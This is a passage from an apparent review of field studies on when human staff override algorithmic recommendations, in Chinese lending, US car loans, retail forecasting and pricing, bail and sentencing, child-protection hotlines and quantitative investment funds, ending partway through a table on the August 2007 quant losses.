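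The loan officers in 2023 were new hires from other financial institutions, not the ones who had made the decisions before 2021. When an application arrives, a customer officer collects the borrower's details. The AI adds more than 20,000 variables from credit registries, data vendors and other sources. It recommends approval or rejection and, in either case, gives an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who talks online with the borrower and the customer officer for about half an hour, makes the decision and writes down the reasons.

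Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans, and the average terms also differed widely from its recommendations.

| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit per loan | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

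By this estimate, the officers raised profit by an average of 1,044 yuan per loan, or about 9%. As a share of the money lent, the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

### Which loans gained and which lost

Chen and colleagues then looked for loan features associated with a larger or smaller contribution from the officer. They used the officers' notes to identify soft information. One officer, for example, wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation, which was now finished.

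Each number in the table is the difference in the officer's contribution to profit between loans with and without the feature, in percentage points of the money lent.

| Feature of the loan | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | | |
| Long note by the officer | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Note on business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Note on family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
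| Note explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| **Agency problems** | | | |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| **Algorithm aversion, as the study measures it** | | | |
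| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already used | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| **Mental fatigue** | | | |
| Approval at the busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Approval just before or after a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

All 12 differences for the full year are larger than chance would easily explain, but they are small compared with the overall variation between loans. The statistical model explains only 3% of that variation, even with all 12 features and controls for the month, industry and officer.

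The agency problems have fairly clear explanations. An officer may be lenient with someone from the same province. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to keep them from misrepresenting applications, but may visit remote areas less often. The company also encouraged competition among officers, with a large screen in the meeting room that showed everyone's approvals in real time, so an officer who had fallen behind had a reason to approve the next borrower.

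On 1 July 2024, the company changed how it evaluated officers. Until then it had no formal policy, and its officers, who received a salary and a bonus, had reason to focus on the number of loans they approved. The new policy based half of the evaluation on the number of loans approved and half on the default rate of the loans approved over the previous 12 months.

After the change, notes on business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains. The losses on loans to people from the officer's own province and on loans from remote areas shrank and became indistinguishable from zero. But the loss associated with falling behind colleagues grew, perhaps because the number of approvals still made up half of the evaluation. The losses attributed to aversion and fatigue also grew. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on the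 quality of their loans.

Factors other than the policy could also explain these changes. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approved loans from the one that found borrowers, which could by itself have reduced the pressure to approve loans. The officers also had six more months of experience with the AI. Finally, the study leaves out loans that borrowers were still drawing on or repaying when the researchers collected the data. This probably removed more loans from the second half of the year, so the two halves may contain different kinds of borrowers.

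### How much the officers really added

Chen and colleagues had to estimate the profit the company would have made by following the AI, and the officers' apparent contribution depends heavily on the estimation method.

In a worked example from Chen and colleagues, the estimated gain from overruling the AI depends on an assumption about how much the customer would have borrowed. The AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest. The officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowing rises in proportion to the limit, so this borrower would have drawn only 50,000 yuan under the AI's limit. The loan earned a profit of 5,933 yuan, compared with an estimated 3,491 under the AI's terms, so the officer's changes appear to have added 2,442. But the borrower could have drawn the full 100,000 under the AI's limit. In that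 case, the profit at the AI's higher interest rate would have been about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's changes would have cost the company about 1,049.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits borrow more. This is weak support, because officers may give higher limits to borrowers who ask for more. When the researchers instead assumed that people would borrow the same amount, up to the AI's limit, most of the links with soft information became too weak to distinguish from chance. The strongest remaining link was for notes that explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow. All three links with agency problems could still be distinguished from chance.

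Loan size matters so much because the study defines profit as the present value of the borrower's repayments, discounted at a rate that banks charge each other, minus the money lent. Almost any increase in lending looks profitable by this measure because the company usually recovers at least its principal, since China does not allow personal bankruptcy and collectors may put pressure on a borrower's relatives. Dividing average profit by average credit limit gives about 8.1 yuan per 100 yuan of credit for the officers and 9.5 for the AI, so the officers' estimated advantage came from approving more credit. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the officers' time, including the half-hour interviews.

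For the 61% of loans that the AI would have rejected, the study makes another strong assumption, that the company would have lent the AI's recommended amount to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, and that this person would have repaid just as the actual borrower did. The estimate therefore leaves out any benefit from the AI avoiding a bad borrower. But if the company could not have found another borrower, the AI's profit on these applications would have been zero and the officers' contribution would be much larger than estimated.

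The sample also contains only approved loans, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping information on applicants it rejects. Chen and colleagues argue that this does no harm. The company told them that officers rarely reject someone the AI has approved, so both should have rejected the missing applicants. This cannot be checked from the files. If officers did reject some applicants the AI had approved, the study misses both the losses they avoided and the good customers they lost. Researchers also cannot calculate how often officers overrode the AI's rejections, because there is no record of the rejections they accepted.

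The evidence on algorithm aversion is the least convincing part of the study, although one officer told the researchers that officers, with more than ten years' experience, had "better judgement than the model". The first of the two measures of aversion is only whether the borrower has loans elsewhere. These cases are complicated, and officers may handle them worse than the AI does even if they like and trust it. The second measure, asking for documents that the AI has already used, could equally reflect careful checking. Officers also made these requests less often when their notes contained soft information, so the measure may partly reflect interviews in which they learned little. The effect of this second measure was no longer distinguishable from chance when the researchers accounted for all the features together.

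The measures of fatigue have a similar weakness. One of the busiest hours is 10 to 11 in the morning, when officers may be rushed but have worked for only two or three hours.

The finding about agency problems is the strongest, because it holds when the assumption is changed and matches the result of the American experiment. In both companies, decisions were worse where officers had a reason to want the loan approved. The finding is useful because an employer can change what it rewards more easily than how its staff feel about algorithms.

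### Car loans in the pandemic

The American experiment covered loans from 2013 to mid-2019, a period of steady growth. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, asked what happened to automated underwriting when the pandemic disrupted jobs and incomes. US rules require monthly reports on car loans that lenders bundle into publicly traded securities, and the reports show whether software or a person underwrote each loan.

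Lenders do not assign decisions to software or people at random, but at the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance of an automated decision jumps at certain credit scores. At Nissan, for example, software is noticeably more likely to handle a borrower with a score just above 720 than one just below it. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff should otherwise be much alike, so Khoei used about 180,000 loans near these cutoffs to estimate the effect of automation. As a second test, Khoei compared lenders that automated all their decisions with lenders that used both software and people.

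Before the pandemic, borrowers near the cutoffs defaulted at about the same rate whichever method the lender used. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much worse the automated loans performed after the pandemic began.

| Borrower defaulted within | Software compared with people, near the cutoffs | Fully automated lenders compared with mixed ones |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | +3.6 | +1.2 |
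| 24 months | +9.1 | +1.9 |
| 36 months | +14.3 | +2.6 |

The direction of the effect in the first column is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of borrowers near the cutoffs defaulted within 36 months, so an effect of 14.3 points would have to apply to an unusually risky group among them. Crossing a cutoff changed the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points, so the method scales up the small difference in defaults, along with any error in it. The second column does not have this problem, but fully automated lenders may have differed from mixed ones in other ways that mattered in the pandemic. In that comparison, the increase in defaults was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value.

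Khoei argues that human underwriters adapted faster than the software. After the pandemic began, they approved smaller and shorter loans than the software did for similar borrowers. They could have known which industries were laying people off, and that government support was temporarily inflating credit scores. Lenders had trained the models on years without that support or those layoffs, and could not retrain them until new borrowers had time to default. The gap later narrowed, as expected if lenders updated their models when data on those defaults arrived.

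This explanation is plausible, but the data show only what the underwriters approved, not what they were thinking. The results were also still changing during 2025. In the July draft of *When Models Fail*, automated underwriting did better than people before the pandemic, and loan terms did not change significantly afterwards. In the September draft, the two methods had performed equally well before the pandemic, and the change in loan terms was the main evidence that people adapted. In both drafts, automated loans got worse relative to human ones.

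Mixed lenders, which unlike fully automated ones had human underwriters, could send them only some of the difficult applications. The share of loans these lenders handled automatically fell by just 2.6 percentage points. Khoei attributes this to a shortage of trained underwriters, who take a long time to develop judgement and learn a lender's policies.

In March 2020, some online lenders to small businesses cut back or stopped lending. In *Models behaving badly* (2025), Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz attribute this to *model risk*, the danger that a model no longer suits the conditions it is used in. The lenders had no recent repayments to check their models against, so stopping could be sensible even if a lender's model later turned out to be accurate.

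A lender that reviewed its records at the end of 2019 would have had little reason to keep its underwriters, who had either done worse than the software or done about as well at a higher cost. The records that could have shown their value only appeared once borrowers who took out loans during the pandemic began to default. By then, the lender would already have needed the underwriters for months.

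## Records of overrides in retail, courts and child protection

Shops, courts and child-protection agencies often record both what a system recommended and what staff then did. These records cover thousands of real decisions by professionals, which laboratory experiments cannot provide. But they rarely show why staff overrode the system, and often cannot show what would have happened if staff had followed its recommendation.

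How much outcome data is missing depends on the kind of decision. If a planner raises a sales forecast from 500 units to 700, later sales show which number was closer. If a manager cuts a recommended price, nobody learns how much would have sold without the cut. The selective-label problem arises again when a judge detains a defendant, because nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court.

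### Which changes to a forecast help

Many companies use software to forecast demand for each product, and employees called demand planners then adjust the forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues take as a sign of optimism.

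The difference between large and small adjustments makes sense if planners make them for different reasons. An earlier draft from 2006, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, describes the software as a simple method that projects a product's own past sales forward. Its forecasts don't account for a supermarket's upcoming promotion, so a planner who knows about one has a good reason to make a large change. A planner who moves a forecast from 500 to 510 probably has no such information. However, some planners may have raised forecasts out of caution as well as optimism, because they wanted extra stock in case demand was high, and a measure of accuracy would count that as a mistake.

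A tight limit on the size of adjustments improved forecasts in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, but at these four companies it would have blocked many of the most useful adjustments and allowed the least useful ones. A company could instead discourage small adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, ask planners whether their forecasts would be less accurate if they made half as many adjustments and spent the time chatting with colleagues.

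A more accurate forecast is not always more profitable, so it helps to measure profit directly. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured it at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's summary, the merchants overrode 71% of the tool's recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. Merchants did better than the tool on products with growing sales, but worse on mature and declining ones.

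A product that is still growing has a short sales history, so the tool has little to learn from and a merchant's knowledge is more useful. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a retailer could restrict the overseers instead of the system by letting merchants override the tool only for growing products, which the retailer can identify in advance.

An override rate can also combine good and bad reasons for departing from the same system. The software that chose boxes in Alibaba's warehouses did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes save material by using a smaller box than it recommended. Other workers switched to a larger box, which saved no material, perhaps because it was easier to pack.

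### An old pricing rule at Zara

The Spanish clothing chain Zara holds clearance sales that last 10 to 12 weeks. A manager for each country decides every week which prices to cut. Managers used to cut a price if the stock was selling too slowly to run out before the sale ended. In 2008 Zara tested software that chose prices to maximise revenue, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8%.

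Selling everything can bring in less money than leaving some stock unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and could sell 70 at €50 or all 100 at €30. The higher price brings in €3,500 and the lower one €3,000. A manager who sees the 30 unsold coats may still feel that the higher price was a mistake.

Zara expected its managers to follow its software's price recommendations but let them make the final decision, and paid them in proportion to revenue. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in the winter sale of 2010, managers followed 61% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in countries where franchises ran them. When they departed from a recommendation, they usually chose a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave the price alone, while the median decision was to cut it by 20%.

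The managers seem to have kept using the old rule. For each extra week that the stock was likely to last, the chance of an override rose by about one percentage point. Managers had also usually merged price categories, which left them with fewer prices to set. Each additional category raised the chance of an override by 2.6 points in countries with Zara's own stores but lowered it by 1.5 points in franchise countries, perhaps because franchise managers were more willing to let the software handle a heavy workload.

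Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call this *status quo bias*, a preference for the existing way of doing things. It can lead people to override a system even if they don't distrust algorithms and have never seen one fail. However, the records cannot show that any particular price cut was wrong, because nobody saw what would have sold at the recommended price. The main evidence against the overrides comes from the pilot.

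In 2011 Zara then added a measure of managers' performance to their screens, the revenue from the sale as a share of what the stock would have fetched at full price. This had no clear effect on how often they followed the software. In 2012 Zara added each manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year for comparison. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own stores. A manager may not know whether a score of 62 is good, but can see that it is worse than last year's 68.

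Zara made each change for everyone at once, so this estimate assumes that the two groups of countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. Adherence rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that difference would probably have appeared anyway, because extreme groups tend to move back towards the average. Revenue performance was better in 2013 than in 2010, as Zara had hoped, but many other things could have changed in those three years.

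### Sixty-two judges with the same algorithm

Bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and some are much better than others at overriding an algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime before the case ended. An algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

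Judges may override the algorithm because they disagree with it about who is risky, or only because they prefer to release more people. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 the algorithm rated least risky. The judge had detained some of the algorithm's 80, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

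On average, the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The two groups of judges had similar override rates and overrode the algorithm for defendants who were similar on the facts it used. They also had similar politics and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Judges in this city usually decided by reading a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts of this kind, such as details of the charges, the defendant's housing and a court officer's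 concerns.

To see whether these facts helped, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, so the extra facts had probably improved their decisions. For the other judges, the extra facts mostly added noise, and they did worse than their model, much like the clinicians whom Goldberg's equations imitated.

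In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also released fewer later defendants after hearing the unrelated case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate was about 12 percentage points lower two work periods later, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

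A court that banned overrides would avoid the mistakes most judges make when they overrule the algorithm, but it would also lose the contribution of its best judges. Letting only the best judges override would be difficult, because they make up 10% of the 62, or about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Their override rates would not distinguish them from the others either.

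### Why a randomised trial found no effect

Angelova and colleagues had no group of judges who worked without the algorithm, so they could not test whether its advice improved decisions. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did test this for another risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, which is based on nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signature or to require cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see this recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

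| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| System recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing judges the recommendations did not significantly change the share of decisions that were wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their decisions matched the recommendations about as often when they had not seen them. Showing the recommendations raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

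Decisions changed so little that the trial could hardly have found a large change in errors. If showing the recommendation changed 5.6% of decisions, and 60% of those changes were for the better, the error rate would fall by only 1.1 points under the accuracy formula, too little to detect reliably in 1,891 cases. The result is better evidence that the advice had little influence than that it was useless. Grimon and Mills (2025) also point out in *Better Together?* that the trial evaluated only one judge.

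The judge may have been right to resist the recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following all of them would have produced more errors than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw them, and would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county gives great weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes.

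This result and the finding that most bail judges do worse than an algorithm can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared people and algorithm at the same release rate, which tests only how well each ranks defendants by risk. The Wisconsin comparison also counts it as an error when the system's limit for cash bail is too low. A score can rank people well and still give bad recommendations if its cut-off is wrong. In that case, the county should move the cut-off before blaming the judge for overriding the system.

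### Judges with other aims

Bail judges are supposed to consider only risk, but sentencing judges may also consider how much blame the offender deserves. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score to help keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score influenced judges. People who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

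Even so, fewer than half of the people with such a recommendation avoided prison or jail. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, which left the overall rate of incarceration unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The scores also seemed to influence sentences less over time, whereas their influence should have grown if judges had become complacent. They suggest the influence declined because judges did not find the scores useful.

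Much of the disagreement concerned age. Young people reoffend more often, so they received high scores, but judges have long been lenient towards them because they see young people as less to blame. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. This leniency is another case of the omitted-payoff problem, and counting it as a prediction error would make judges seem worse at predicting than they are.

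Other departures were harder to justify, as judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges' systematic departures suggest they had other aims, and that using the score led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

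How much harm these overrides did in Virginia depends on the state's goals. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation. Fewer people went to prison and sentences were shorter, but reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If this assumption is roughly right, the overrides worked against the legislature's aim of reducing imprisonment but may have prevented a few crimes.

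Judges may also care about their own careers. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A recommendation to release can therefore protect the judge from blame. In Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, which is consistent with judges fearing less blame for a mistake. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders was designed to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, but sentences fell on average, possibly because a low score made leniency safer for judges.

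Public attention can also lead judges to follow the algorithm more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model of an overseer who faces an extra penalty for being wrong after rejecting advice. It also shows that making judges more accountable can increase adherence without improving their decisions.

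### Hotline staff who saw the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records about the family. If the part of the score that predicts removal from home reached 18, the software marked an investigation as "mandatory". Staff could decide not to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

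The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some of the facts, so staff had seen some incorrect scores. This accident gave researchers a rare opportunity, because they could never deliberately show false scores in real cases of suspected abuse. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

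Staff were good at finding cases whose displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They also seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated cases that should have scored higher led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, staff were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

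Staff were less good at finding scores that were too high. Below the top range of scores, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. They investigated 66% of all cases the software marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Automation bias may explain why they investigated some of the mistakenly marked cases, but others may have deserved an investigation because of what the caller said.

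This is the reverse of what happened in the mammography experiment with a commercial AI tool, where specialists dismissed false marks but overlooked cancers that the tool had missed. Hotline staff had to deal with each call whether or not the score was high, and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also made these decisions before without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who learn the job with the score on the screen would do as well.

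The staff may never have realised that the scores were faulty. If they read the file, formed their own opinion and gave the score only some weight, their decisions would be closer to the correct score than to the wrong one. This protects against errors even if nobody notices them, but a fault can then go unreported for a long time.

### What a supervisor's approval adds

Staff in Allegheny still overrode the system despite the approval rule, declining to investigate about a third of the cases marked as mandatory. The rule may have made them more reluctant to do so. Before the county introduced the score, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory investigation, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But the county introduced the score, the label and the approval rule together, so it is unclear from the study how much the rule contributed to the increase.

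Such a rule helps only if the overrides are doing harm overall or the supervisor can tell which ones are wrong. Suppose staff propose 100 overrides of a yes-or-no system, and 40 of them are right. Without a supervisor, the organisation would make 20 fewer correct decisions than if it had followed the system. A supervisor who refuses half of the overrides at random would reduce that loss to about 10. One who refuses 10 of the right overrides and 45 of the wrong ones would turn it into a gain of 15. But if 60 of the 100 overrides had been right, refusing half at random would have reduced a gain of 20 to about 10.

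Allegheny's rule required staff to get permission to leave a high-scoring case alone, but not to investigate a low-scoring one. This is reasonable if missing an abused child is much worse than making an unnecessary visit, but it gives staff less reason to question a score that is too high.

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, by contrast, the court officers who prepared the reports could recommend that the judge depart from the algorithm, but only in certain situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The judge could ignore both the officer and the algorithm, so the supervisor controlled only the officer's recommendation, not the decision to override.

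### Better decisions without more obedience

The Allegheny records cannot show whether the score made children safer. Grimon and Mills tested whether a similar tool did so in another US county, in a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, they could also look up a score that predicted the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. They looked it up in at least 73% of those decisions.

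In the group with access to the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% relative to the other group, although the teams carried out no more investigations overall. The researchers avoided the selective-label problem because hospital records exist for children whether or not anyone investigates their families. A broader index of harm also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations. The benefits were concentrated among the children at risk of the most serious harm.

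The teams did not achieve this by investigating more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams considered whether a visit would help, which the score left out. A family with a long history of reports may have a high score but already be receiving all the help the agency can offer, while a visit could make a big difference to a lower-scoring family that has just taken in a violent partner. Notes from the meetings suggest that access to the score led teams to pay more attention to family structure and recent changes. Because the score summarised the family's history, teams may have had more time to discuss the new allegation.

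The tool also seems to have corrected a tendency to investigate too many low-risk Black families. Teams that had the score investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, with no detectable rise in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so this finding is less certain.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They had to calculate this because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm made the decisions. The fall in admissions is stronger evidence, and a manager who judged the tool by how often staff followed it would have missed that fall.

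### Information, feedback and aims

| Overseers | Useful facts the system lacked | Outcomes they could learn from | Aims the system did not share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand planners | News of promotions and other events | Actual sales, which test both forecasts | Possibly avoiding shortages |
| Zara's managers | Little sign of any | Revenue, but only at the price they chose | Clearing the stock |
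| Bail judges | Details in the written report | Misconduct by people they released | None that the law allowed |
| Virginia's sentencing judges | Not clear from the records | Reoffending, often years later | Leniency towards the young |
| Child-protection staff | The new allegation and recent changes | Findings from the cases they investigated | Making visits where they would help |

Extra information alone did not make overrides accurate. All 62 bail judges received the same kind of report, but most would have done better if they had ignored the information in it that the algorithm did not use. The judges worked alone, so they had no colleague to point out, for example, that an out-of-state address predicts little. Child-protection teams discussed each case together, and Grimon and Mills think this may have helped them use what they knew.

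Staff sometimes override a system to pursue an aim it was not designed to serve, and these overrides can be good or bad. Zara's managers wanted to clear their stock, even though the company rewarded revenue, including through their pay. The child-protection teams wanted to make visits that would help, which was closer to the agency's purpose than predicting removal from home, as the score did. An organisation therefore has to decide which aim it prefers before it can count overrides as mistakes. In Virginia, that would have meant deciding whether a 20-year-old should go to prison for being likely to reoffend.

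Feedback might improve overrides, but in most of these settings overseers see only the results of their own decisions. Zara's managers changed their behaviour only when they could compare their revenue with an earlier figure, and even that comparison did not show what the software would have earned. A bail judge would learn most from a comparison with the algorithm at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues needed nearly 38,000 cases to estimate this for the court as a whole, and still could not produce reliable estimates for most individual judges.

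## Case reports from investment funds that departed from their models

A fund manager can see every evening how much a model has made or lost, whereas a bail judge may wait months to learn whether a release was a mistake. But luck affects a fund's returns so much that even several years of them may not show whether the model works. Investment firms keep their models secret, so most of what outsiders know about overrides comes from interviews and from firms' own accounts of a few famous episodes.

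### How a quantitative fund makes money

A quantitative fund uses a model to choose its investments. Researchers look for patterns in past data that predicted which stocks would do better than others, and the fund buys the stocks that the model ranks highest. Many funds also *sell short* the lowest-ranked stocks, which means they sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. A *market-neutral* fund keeps equal amounts in bought and shorted stocks, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly affect it.

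Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, describe a simple market-neutral strategy. Every day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. It makes money if prices tend to overshoot and then move back. Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline partly to competition.

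Hedge funds typically made up for such declines by borrowing. With leverage of 8 to 1, a fund with $100 of its own money holds $400 of stocks and has sold short another $400, so its gains and losses are four times those of a fund with $100 on each side.

Each bet a fund makes may be only slightly better than a coin toss. Researchers at the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies found that French shares were more likely to rise when it was sunny in Paris, according to Bloomberg's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*, but the pattern held only slightly more than half the time. If a prediction is right 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 independent bets for its expected lead over a coin toss to reach twice the typical effect of luck. A fund that made one bet per trading day would need 40 years, while a fund that made 10,000 a year would need one year. These figures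 assume that the bets are independent, but thousands of positions can lose money at the same time.

### Bad luck, a crowded trade or a broken model

A run of losses may be bad luck, in which case the fund should usually wait. Or the model may have stopped working, perhaps because other traders have discovered the pattern it relies on, and the fund should then abandon it. The fund may instead be in a *crowded trade*, a position that many funds hold at once. If some of them have to sell, prices move against the rest, even if the model's forecasts are as good as before.

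These explanations are hard to tell apart using returns alone. Suppose a fund has a real edge averaging 5% a year, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year. Over 16 years, the edge should add 80 points, twice the 40-point standard deviation due to luck over that period. Two standard deviations is a common threshold for statistical significance, but about half of such funds would still fall short of it.

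The invented fund has about a 19% chance of losing money over any three years, compared with 50% for a fund with no edge. A three-year loss is therefore about 2.6 times as likely if the fund has no edge. By Bayes' rule, a client who was 90% sure of the edge before the loss, and knew nothing else about the fund's results, should still be 78% sure after it.

### Four days in August 2007

In June and July 2007, losses on US mortgages hurt several hedge funds. Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund or bank trading desk then sold a market-neutral portfolio of shares, perhaps to raise cash to repay lenders, since shares were easier to sell than mortgage investments.

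In a follow-up paper, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) revised some details of this account. They found signs that funds had been selling steadily since July, and identified a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of Monday 6 August.

Sales like these hurt every fund with similar positions. Khandani and Lo imagine a pointless strategy that buys stocks with odd identification numbers and sells short those with even ones. If many funds used it and a large one suddenly closed its positions, the odd stocks would fall, the even stocks would rise and the other funds using the strategy would lose money. Real funds often hold similar positions because their researchers study the same historical data.

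Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they calculated what their simple strategy would have earned.

| Date | Without extra borrowing | With 8 to 1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The standard deviation of the strategy's daily return in 2006 had been 0.52%, so these moves were extraordinary. Yet the US stock market rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday. Before trading opened on Thursday, many funds probably cut their positions, by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits. Khandani and Lo call this "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", because each fund's sales added to the others' losses. From Wednesday, some of the traders who usually buy when others sell also seem to have withdrawn.

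The next table shows what a fund would have gained or lost in total from Tuesday to Friday under different decisions, as a percentage of its starting capital. The figures come from the leveraged daily returns and exclude trading costs. The last column shows what the totals would have been if Friday had been as bad as Thursday.

| Decision | Actual Friday | Friday as bad as Thursday |
|---|---|---|
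| Keep every position | −3.7% | −38.8% |
| Sell half on Wednesday evening | −9.9% | −27.4% |
| Sell half on Thursday evening | −15.6% | −33.1% |
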